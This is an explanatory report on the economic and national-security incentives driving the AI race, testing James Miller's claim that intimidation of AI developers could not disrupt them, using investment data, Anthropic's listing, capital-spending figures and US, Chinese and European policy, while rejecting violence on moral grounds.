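# Economic and National-Security Incentives in the AI Race, and Whether Intimidation Could Disrupt Them

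## What is the AI race, and what is claimed about intimidation?

The AI race is the competition in which companies and states hurry to develop artificial intelligence because they fear that a rival will get ahead. The main competitors are a small group of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. At the end of 2026, the leading three are American: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google, with its laboratory Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's AI business, which makes the Grok models, are trying to catch up, as are Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

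An AI model is a large program that learns from huge amounts of text and other data until it can converse, write software and carry out long tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model settled two unsolved questions about black holes, produced original, working designs for three electronic devices and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Results on everyday office work are more mixed. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, but Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that neither they nor four other models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee when tested on Epoch's own tasks.

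The companies compete for customers, investors' money, researchers and chips. Many of them also aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The journal American Affairs describes a common belief in the United States that progress will speed up sharply once AGI is reached, and that the first company or country to reach it will gain decisive economic and military advantages. If that is right, coming second is worth very little, which is why people call it a "race" rather than a competition.

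The bank JPMorganChase calls the AI contest between the United States and China "fundamentally a two-country race", with the United States ahead in frontier models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had plans for $650 billion in 2026 alone. The gap between the models themselves is narrower than these figures suggest. Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, described Moonshot AI as quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

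It's less clear that the two countries are running the same race. Kyle Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, argued in *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) that American firms are spending heavily on data centres in pursuit of AGI, while Chinese firms compete mostly on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI, but Chinese policymakers talk about it less. The word "race" may also be partly a lobbying tool. The host of a June 2026 Brookings discussion, *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, remarked that people who use the word often do so to argue that energy production must grow and that regulation of AI companies should stay light.

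### The claim and its premises

On 22 September 2025, James Miller published a short post, *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, on LessWrong, an online forum where people worried about catastrophic risk from AI often debate. Miller (2025) argues against the idea that someone who expects AI to kill everyone, and who judges actions only by their results, should favour violence against AI developers. Most of the post's eighteen brief arguments concern backlash, but one concerns the incentives behind the AI race. Miller argues that AI is an unprecedented economic opportunity and that governments perceive it as a national-security necessity. Together, these incentives create momentum, meaning that AI development tends to continue when one person, company or project drops out. Miller thinks violence is unlikely to disrupt that momentum meaningfully, and writes that "No amount of intimidation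 is likely to overcome these structural forces."

"No amount" is very strong wording, but "is likely" makes the claim a judgement of probability. One frightened company slowing down would therefore not refute it. A pattern of such cases, along with a slowdown at the frontier, would be strong evidence against it.

Miller made this argument in four sentences and cited no data for it. A commenter on the post objected that errors in arguments like this go uncorrected, because people who favour violence are unlikely to point them out. Miller replied that two AI systems had looked for mistakes. One had suggested making the best case for the other side, but Miller declined for fear that readers would take it out of context. That fear seems reasonable, but the argument has had little testing.

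The claim depends on four premises:

- The economic pull is strong. Companies and investors expect enough profit from AI that they will keep paying for it through setbacks.
- The security pull is strong. Governments believe that falling behind would put them in danger.
- The two pulls together outlast the loss of any one participant.
- Fear cannot change the pulls themselves.

The security premise, which Miller worded as "perceived", is about what governments believe. It can hold even if AI turns out to matter less for military power than they think. But Miller also wrote that states view AI supremacy as existential. That is a stronger claim, and it fits poorly with Chan's account of Chinese policy. A government mainly interested in cheap, widely used AI in factories may very much want to succeed without believing that its survival depends on reaching AGI first.

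Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known people to warn that AI could cause human extinction, makes the fullest argument for the premise about losing a participant. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) asked what would happen if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided to shut it down. Google would fire Hassabis and appoint somebody else. If Google's founders closed its AI research altogether, the researchers would leave for other companies. If a government ruined one developer, the others would buy the chips that Nvidia, the main supplier, could no longer sell to it. These are examples of replacement, in which rivals take over the work, staff, chips or customers of a developer that slows down. None of them involves private violence, which shows that the mechanism doesn't depend on why a participant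 drops out. But they are thought experiments, and whether replacement is as fast and complete as Yudkowsky supposes is an empirical question.

This premise covers the loss of one participant, while the conclusion's "no amount" covers losses of any size. Several commenters and later writers noticed the gap. *Taking political violence seriously*, another LessWrong post, objects that the usual arguments show lone acts are futile but skip the obvious follow-up question about coordinated violence on a larger scale. The post holds that this would be impractical too. That may well be true, but it needs its own argument, since participants can be replaced only while someone remains to replace them.

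The premise that "fear cannot change anything" is the hardest to pin down. It makes most sense as a claim about incentives, because read literally it would contradict Miller's prediction, in the rest of the post, that fear would change a good deal, mostly for the worse. A threat can frighten an executive, but it doesn't make AI less profitable or a rival state less worrying, so the executive's successor would have the same reasons to continue. The main question is then whether fear could change the incentives themselves, for instance by raising the cost of insurance, staff or capital enough to reduce the expected profit.

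Miller did not believe the two incentives were strong enough to defeat every kind of pressure, because then they would defeat treaties too. In the same post, he calls international coordination, above all between the United States and China, perhaps the only viable path to real safety guarantees, and he counts damage to it among the harms of violence. He thinks intimidation is the wrong way to change these incentives, and someone could fully agree with him and still think the race can be stopped.

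### What "disrupt" could mean

Miller wrote that violence would not "meaningfully disrupt" the momentum of AI development, but did not define the phrase. It could refer to at least five outcomes, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

- Development could stop. On Yudkowsky's standard this means everywhere, because a dangerous system built in one country can harm people in all the others.
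- It could be that the same systems arrive, only later.
- The work could move to another company, city or country and carry on at much the same speed.
- Developers could change how they work: how much they publish, whom they let inspect their models, how carefully they test, who ends up in charge.
- Development could speed up, if frightened leaders or governments decide that safety lies in getting there first.

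Miller expected intimidation to produce the last three outcomes, with conduct becoming more secretive. Several outcomes can happen at once. For example, one developer might fall six months behind schedule while its staff move to a competitor and the frontier overall is not delayed. Looking only at the first developer would make the intimidation seem successful.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much a delay is worth. Yudkowsky accepted that shutting down part of the world's AI research would delay progress, but argued that the delay would be very short. Closing 5% of the research would set the field back by less than 5%, because much of the work has to happen in sequence and extra researchers don't speed it up proportionally. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to kill everyone unless the world bans it, so in his view a short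 delay would only postpone that outcome. Someone who thinks the risk is smaller, or that safety research is close to catching up, would value the same few months much more. Pacing, which means deliberately holding AI capabilities to a speed that safety work can match, relies on the hope that extra time will help in this way. But it requires developers to use that time for safety work, and a delay that comes with less openness and more haste might leave safety researchers with less to work with than before.

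The scale of the goal also matters. Yudkowsky granted that keeping a data centre out of one American state may hold down electricity prices there for a while. That would benefit residents, but it does nothing about a risk that could come from a data centre anywhere.

### Three kinds of pressure

In this report, intimidation means violence, or the threat of it, by private people who want to change AI developers' conduct through fear. This excludes threats by governments and threats against the industry's critics, though the latter also happen. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the AI companies' claims, said in April 2026 that an investor had called for violence against him.

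State coercion means threats or force by a government against a developer or another state, ranging from legal orders backed by penalties to military action. In a mild case from 2026, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models. It lifted them after Anthropic added more safeguards, the Washington Examiner reported alongside Zimmermann's article. At the other extreme is a treaty that Yudkowsky proposes. Its signatories would gather the specialised chips for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If diplomacy failed, they would be willing to use conventional military force against a state that built an unmonitored data centre.

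Lawful pressure covers protest, votes, lawsuits, legislation, staff petitions, boycotts and investors' decisions. It isn't fully separate from state coercion, because people can lawfully campaign for a law that the state then enforces by coercion. It can also be hard to distinguish from intimidation. A commenter on Miller's post asked whether a hunger strike outside a developer's office is close to violence, because the striker's death would leave the company's staff with enormous guilt. The strike isn't intimidation under the definition used here, because the striker threatens nobody else and guilt is different from fear for one's own safety.

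These three need separate tests because they would have to work through different mechanisms. Yudkowsky distinguishes lawful force from other force by arguing that, in a state that functions well, it is predictable and avoidable. It comes from a few sources, and people can avoid it by learning and following their rules. A developer that receives a legal order knows what would satisfy the government, while one that receives an anonymous threat doesn't know whether giving in would end the danger, and so has less reason to give in. Yudkowsky acknowledged that many real governments fall short of this ideal. An arbitrary government may frighten a company much as a private attacker does.

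Intimidation differs even more from laws and treaties in how many developers it affects. Pressure on one developer fails if its rivals are free to take its place. A law binds every developer in a country, and a treaty with real enforcement could bind nearly all developers worldwide, so if intimidation fails because of replacement, that is little evidence that treaties would fail too. Likewise, Anthropic added safeguards under export controls, but that is no sign that it would do anything similar if a stranger threatened its staff.

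### The moral objection

Nearly everyone in this debate who argues that violence would fail also believes that it would be wrong even if it succeeded. In April 2026, after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026) that violence is both immoral and ineffective, and that "It would be immoral even if it were effective." PauseAI, a protest group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, also condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", in a statement quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The essay *Terrorism is bad actually* gives a reason that isn't specific to AI, which is that civilisation rests on the idea that people settle their conflicts with words.

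The moral objection doesn't depend on whether threats work. If research showed that threats sometimes slow a company down, someone who rejects violence on principle would have no reason to reconsider. The evidence can matter to the person Miller had in mind, who counts only consequences and thinks the stakes are so high that ordinary rules no longer apply. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, answered that person, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

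Critics of the AI safety movement argue that anyone who says only that violence doesn't work must be ready to support it once it does. Mowshowitz considered this perhaps the worst argument of all. He explained that effectiveness gets so much attention because almost everyone already agrees that the violence is immoral, while it isn't obvious whether it would work.

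## How strongly does money push AI development forward?

A steep fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 tested Miller's economic premise that the money will keep coming through setbacks. The motives for spending on AI would respond differently to bad news. The hope of a huge future market could fade within weeks if investors lost faith, but a company with a 30-year lease on a data centre would still owe the rent.

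### The prize, and what a short lead is worth

Anthropic gives the clearest view of how much money is at stake, because it had to publish its accounts before listing on the stock market in November 2026. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was almost $17 billion, about twelve times the figure for the same quarter a year earlier, according to the company's filing (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). Over those twelve months, the number of customers paying $100,000 or more rose from about 950 to about 11,900.

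The $81 billion in Ehsan's title is a "run rate" for the end of October. Anthropic calculates this by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times monthly subscription fees, so one strong month can raise the figure a lot. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives a more conservative estimate of $68 billion.

Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion, beating the record SpaceX set in June, and the company was worth $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). Investors therefore valued it at nearly 19 times its annualised revenue. Cameron also mentions a value above $2 trillion earlier in the day. The share price fell only about 15% from its peak to the close, so most of the gap seems to come from whether one counts the shares that staff and others have a right to receive later.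 Investors valued OpenAI, which is still private and plans to list in 2027, at $852 billion in March 2026.

Investors can buy at these prices without thinking that success is likely. An investor who sees a one-in-five chance of a tenfold return, and expects to lose everything otherwise, would still double their money on average. This is partly why heavy investment can continue despite widespread talk of a bubble.

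Some companies already make large profits. On 17 November 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, with net income of $65.3 billion. About 93% of the revenue came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). These profits show that demand for chips is real, but Nvidia gets paid whether or not its customers earn back what they spend.

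The prize explains why companies build AI, but explaining their hurry requires looking at how easily customers can leave. Ehsan points out that usage-linked revenue can drop as fast as it rose, and a business that pays by use can move its work to a rival when a better model comes out. A developer that falls a few months behind could lose income this year, apart from any prize for reaching AGI first. In a February article in Fortune (2026), the analyst Brent Thill described the big technology companies as being in "a game of leapfrog".

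Leapfrogging among AI developers somewhat weakens the case that a short lead is worth a fortune, because the leader is soon overtaken. If customers switch easily, being ahead for three months earns only three months of extra business. Being behind can still be very costly, so each developer may have to spend heavily just to keep its place. Formal race models often assume a much larger gap in rewards between first and second place, which fits the belief in a decisive AGI breakthrough better than it fits today's market.

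### Spending that is hard to take back

Capital expenditure means spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and the chips inside them. The four largest spenders together spent just over $200 billion in 2024, according to an April article in Fortune (2026). Their plans for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, or $828 billion with SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives these figures from the companies' October results:

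| Company | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | Negative |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | Negative |
| SpaceX | up to $88 billion | Negative |

(Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure.)

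Before building a data centre, a company weighs future revenue against the full cost of construction. Once it has paid, it can't recover most of that money, so it weighs revenue only against electricity, staff and repairs, which cost much less. Even a company that regrets building a data centre will therefore usually keep running it. If the company goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell the building and the chips to a competitor, perhaps at a price that makes AI cheaper to develop.

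This source of momentum fades because chips lose their value quickly. Companies spread the price of an asset over its expected life, so most of a new data centre's cost doesn't reduce reported profits until later years. Lair (2026) argues in *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI* that the real financial reckoning hasn't yet shown up in the companies' income statements.

Leases and purchase contracts commit companies to future spending. By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had commitments of more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported in IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). About $1.3 trillion was for future lease payments and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta's was over $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that hadn't started, with payments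 running for up to 30 years.

The $3 trillion figure includes some non-AI spending, on some of Meta's consumer hardware and on content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, but leaves out existing debts and leases. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that a Morgan Stanley analysis of seven companies also found about $3 trillion in commitments outside their balance sheets, plus an estimated $770 billion in debts and leases on those balance sheets.

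Some of these contracts are also easier to leave than their length suggests. 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal analysis, describes Meta's lease of the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Meta first agreed to rent it for four years from 2029, at a cost of about $12.3 billion, with options to extend the lease to 20 years. Meta can leave after four years, but this could be expensive because it promised to make up bondholders' losses if it doesn't stay for the full 20. It considers that payment unlikely and records no liability for it.

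### How much income does the spending need?

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that the four largest companies spend the full $740 billion in their 2026 plans, that everything they buy lasts five years and is then worthless, and that the people who finance it want 10% a year. If C is the cost, r the yearly return and n the number of years, the equal annual payment A that recovers the cost is:

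A = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

With C = $740 billion, r = 0.10 and n = 5, A comes to about $195 billion a year. Of this, $148 billion repays the original spending and about $47 billion is the financiers' return. The companies would need the full $195 billion left over each year after paying for electricity, wages and other running costs, so the revenue they need is higher.

These assumptions are only illustrative, and some of the spending is not on AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. The annual payment depends heavily on how long the assets last, rising to about $298 billion if they last three years and falling to about $120 billion if they last ten. A real data centre combines buildings that may stand for decades with chips that could be out of date in a few years.

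The $195 billion a year covers one year of spending. If the companies spent $740 billion every year, by the fifth year they would be recovering five such sums at once, nearly $1 trillion a year. The consultancy Bain & Co., using a different method, estimated that the build-out would require $2 trillion of annual AI revenue by 2030. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* reported this estimate when Alphabet expected to spend at most $93 billion a year, less than half its 2026 plan.

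Anthropic's annualised revenue of $68 billion looks small next to these numbers. Adding it to the cloud companies' AI revenue can count the same dollar twice, because Anthropic spends much of its income on computing power from those companies.

This shortfall could speed up AI development or slow it down. Companies that have already built or leased data centres need many more customers to fill them, and the obvious way to attract customers is to build a better model. But a company that hasn't signed its next contract might decide not to because of the shortfall.

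### Who would lose from a slowdown

The companies that sell computing power to the frontier developers also own parts of them. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Amazon holds nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%. According to Ehsan, Amazon's profit for the second quarter of 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its Anthropic stake. Anthropic has committed to using up to five gigawatts of Amazon's own chips. When Anthropic listed, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft bought another $26 billion of its shares in a private sale, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Made 5,100 Employees Paper Millionaires*. Anthropic will probably spend some of that money on orders from the same three companies.

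A supplier that owns shares in an AI developer loses both sales and share value if the developer slows down, so it has a reason to help a developer that is struggling. But these investments also make demand hard to judge because, as Ehsan notes, nobody can easily tell how much cloud business would exist without them. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* attributes over $1 trillion of the major cloud providers' roughly $2 trillion order backlog to OpenAI and Anthropic. If either developer couldn't pay, several of the world's largest companies would have to rethink what they are building.

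Outside lenders are also financing AI development. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June 2026. A separate company would borrow the money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Its lenders would depend on Anthropic's lease payments, even if they had never bought shares in an AI business.

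Anthropic's staff also have a financial stake in the company. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and Cameron calculates that employees' shares and options were worth over $270 billion at the first day's closing price. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) put the average at more than $40 million each. According to Dina, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, so most of this wealth still depended on how the company did afterward.

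The effect on their behaviour is less clear. A large shareholding gives people a reason to keep the company growing and to avoid decisions that would hurt its share price. But a person with $40 million can also afford to resign, whether from conscience, exhaustion or fear. Fore reports that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. This weakens their personal motive but doesn't remove it, since a higher share price also means more to give away. The money probably has a stronger effect on recruitment, because researchers elsewhere have now seen how much joining a frontier developer early can be worth.

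### The fall in AI shares

On 30 October 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes this partly to AI spending and weak free cash flow, and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. On 5 November, the broader Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The main index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). On 4 December, the Nasdaq Composite fell again, to 24,187 according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026), slightly below its level after the November drop.

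A few years ago, a fall like this might have mattered little to construction, because the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of profits from advertising, software and cloud services. That has changed. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in 2026 for the first time since it listed about 20 years ago, according to Jowi Morales of Tom's Hardware, and its share price dropped when it announced this. Meta's free cash flow fell 91% in the second quarter, as The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reports, and then turned negative. Oracle's had turned negative before either of theirs. It expects positive free cash flow again in 2028, and until then plans to rely partly on finance from suppliers and advance payments from customers, according to IT之家.

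Companies with negative free cash flow can draw on savings for a while, but eventually they have to borrow, sell shares or find partners to build for them. Lenders and shareholders therefore have more power over how fast companies build than they used to. Aleksandar Tomic, a Boston College economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, warned that the borrowing could also raise the cost of capital for other businesses, and that trouble at the technology giants could spread to the rest of the economy.

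So far, this power hasn't produced any visible cut in the 2026 plans. Fortune reported a total of $630 billion in February and close to $700 billion in April. Morales gave $745 billion in July, and the October figure for the four largest companies was $740 billion. The small drop in October may only reflect different ways of counting, but the rapid increases did stop. Meta even raised the already high bottom of its planned range in the same period that its free cash flow collapsed.

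That is decent evidence that the spending can continue when shareholders are nervous, but it's weaker than it looks because companies had already spent most of their 2026 budgets, and signed contracts for much of the rest, when shares fell in November. Their plans for 2027 will be a better test. Evercore and Bank of America forecast in April that AI-related capital expenditure would reach $1 trillion that year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, but that was well before shares fell.

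Anthropic's listing is further evidence of strong demand. The company listed on 19 November, when the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows, and its shares still closed 17% above their initial price. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson who had described shareholders' worries about the same spending in February, told Inc.com that the listing would "encourage a continued investment wave". Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that a 17% gain is about average for an American listing and reflects banks' skill more than demand for AI. He seems right about the 17%, but the $81.3 billion that investors paid on such a bad day is still evidence of demand.

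Anthropic's accounts also show quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowing from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company warned that the growth of its run rate would slow, possibly sharply. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net loss for the third quarter was over $23 billion, but this came mostly from a non-cash charge on financial instruments and is a poor measure of the underlying business.

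### Could investors brake development?

If lenders and shareholders refused to provide more money, the largest companies would have to reduce their spending towards what their operations earn. That would be a real cut for most of them, but they could still spend a great deal. Microsoft's operations alone generated almost $183 billion in its latest financial year. OpenAI looks more exposed. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), Futurum Group expected it to burn through cash for longer than Anthropic, which projected positive cash flow by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic's new money also helps protect it against a bad year.

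Disappointing revenue threatens the economic momentum of AI development much more than the loss of one developer does. Investors can respond to a developer's departure by backing another, as Yudkowsky's examples of replacement suppose, but if they came to doubt the whole industry, the other developers would lose funding at the same time. Cross-ownership between developers and suppliers would spread the damage. The 2026 midterm elections and local opposition to data centres could add to investors' doubts by making construction slower or more expensive.

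Even then, development might slow less than construction. The existing data centres would keep running, and developers could keep finding better ways to use the chips they have. If they ran short of money, they might use more of those chips to serve paying customers and fewer to train the next model, which would slow frontier progress, or they might put everything they had left into trying for one more breakthrough. Chinese developers, which rely less on American shareholders, would also have a chance to catch up. A financial crash could probably delay frontier AI by months or perhaps years, but there is little reason to expect it to end the race.

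To work through the same channel, intimidation would have to make AI look like a noticeably worse investment. If threats forced the four companies to spend an extra $1 billion a year on security, that would add about half of one percent to the $195 billion a year in the example above. If violence frightened investors into demanding a 12% return rather than 10%, the annual payment would rise by about $10 billion, to about $205 billion. The second effect is larger, but even this fairly extreme case adds only about 5%, whereas an asset life of four years instead of five would add about 20%.

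## How does national security push AI development forward?

Governments would still want AI even if investors lost faith in it, mainly because they fear what a rival could do with it. Scholars of international relations call the pattern behind this fear the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind. For example, a state might build missiles only to deter an attack, but its neighbour can't be sure of that and builds missiles too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and both end up spending a great deal without becoming safer, even though neither wanted a war.

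The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is mild when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and defending is easier than attacking, because a frightened state can then buy protection that threatens nobody. It is worst when the two kinds of weapon look alike and attacking is easier.

Defensive uses of AI are very hard to tell from offensive ones, or even military uses from civilian ones. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a spy agency break into them, and chips that run a chatbot can also run a simulated battle. When American companies build huge data centres to sell AI to businesses, Chinese military planners have to consider what else those data centres could do, and American planners have the same problem with Chinese data centres.

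Whether AI favours attackers or defenders is less clear. Defenders can find and fix flaws in their own code before anyone attacks, but an attacker needs only one system whose owner was slow to fix it. The belief that AGI will bring decisive power makes people more pessimistic about defence. If the first country to build AGI could dominate the others, waiting would be dangerous even for a country with only defensive aims.

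Secrecy adds to the fear of rivals. Outsiders can count many of the chips a country buys and photograph its data centres from space, but they can't see a better training method or an unreleased model. Officials who have to guess at a rival's capabilities will tend to guess high, since underestimating them seems the worse mistake.

### American plans and American money

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has "Winning the Race" on its cover, presents the White House's case for developing AI quickly. Its central claim is that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan thus treats wealth and military strength as a single goal. Having the largest ecosystem is also a broader aim than reaching AGI first, because a country could achieve it by selling a lot of fairly ordinary AI.

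Most of the plan is about helping private companies build faster. The White House advised agencies to remove rules that hinder AI, to consider a state's AI regulations before sending it AI-related federal money, and to open federal land to data centres. It also wanted intelligence on foreign frontier projects, and agreements giving the military priority access to companies' computing power in a national emergency. But the plan also acknowledges that nobody understands the inner workings of frontier systems well, which makes them hard to rely on where lives are at stake, and it recommends research on the problem.

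In a January 2026 strategy memo, Pete Hegseth, secretary of the Department of War (the Defense Department's name for itself since late 2025), wrote that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He also told commanders to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Hegseth didn't define the word and may have meant something looser, such as agreement between offices, but either way he was telling commanders to tolerate mistakes for the sake of speed.

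Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A new board can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying the department now treats obstacles in testing and contracting as "operational risks".

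In June 2026, Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Such an advantage would keep other countries behind the United States, so Chinese officials have good reason to find the promise threatening, even if Trump meant it as protection.

Trump also ordered security agencies to buy frontier models from several suppliers, partly to avoid depending on one. This matters for Miller's claim about momentum because the government is deliberately making each developer easier to replace.

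These plans have much less public money behind them than their language suggests. The best-known programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) and compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is combining its supercomputers and scientific data with companies' AI to speed up research in areas such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and chips. The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

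By July 2026, federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission and chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The Department of Energy counted 297 projects in the first year (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The latest large awards were worth $159 million (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

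The Congressional Research Service has estimated that the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. The $5 billion for Genesis is less than 0.02% of GDP today, and less than 1% of the $740 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to spend in 2026. Some reports suggested that the Department of Energy was taking money for Genesis from its other research. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes this.

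The military has a similar gap between orders and budgets. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) points out that an $87.6 billion emergency budget request in June 2026 included no dedicated money for the AI software that Trump's directives called for. Lackey's company sells such software to the military and would gain from a bigger budget, as the article acknowledges. Hegseth has asked for much more money for hardware, including $50 billion to expand autonomous and robotic systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026).

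Hegseth's strategy openly relies on the "hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment" going into AI. The government mostly contributes permission, protection and large, urgent orders. If private investment stopped, the government would have to spend far more than it does now to replace it, and its budgets so far give little sign that it is ready to.

### China's plans, and Europe's

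China's leaders also describe AI as a matter of national strength. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI is "a strategic technology" and that China must master advanced chips and basic software. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI could change how countries fight wars, and accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. China's cabinet, the State Council, had already set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

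China's recent policies are mostly about using AI. In August 2025, the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to bring AI into scientific research, industry, consumer products, public services and government. Its main target is more than 70% adoption of AI-equipped devices and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

In October 2025, the Communist Party adopted recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan that repeat the commitment to AI Plus and call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other technologies. Fear of the United States is easiest to see in chips, because American export controls limit what China can buy. The third round of China's state chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). That is roughly nine times what American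 agencies have committed to Genesis, though the fund supports chips of every kind.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not serving foreign customers through websites or apps. Technology that is already public is exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

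The draft controls suggest that Beijing is worried about AI competition. But the exemption for public technology is also consistent with wanting foreigners to keep using Chinese models. Beijing can present the draft as a defensive response to American controls, while officials in Washington can see it as preparation for a longer contest.

European governments worry more about depending on others. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, and needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. EUbusiness reported that a blueprint from the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposes raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity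 to 15% by 2030. So even governments with little prospect of overtaking the United States or China may speed up construction, because they don't trust those countries to keep supplying them.

### How the two incentives reinforce each other

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps the connection between economic growth and national power in a causal diagram. Chips, electricity and water allow a country to run data centres, whose computing power adds to its national power. When demand for computing exceeds supply, the shortage prompts investment, and after a delay the new capacity makes room for more demand.

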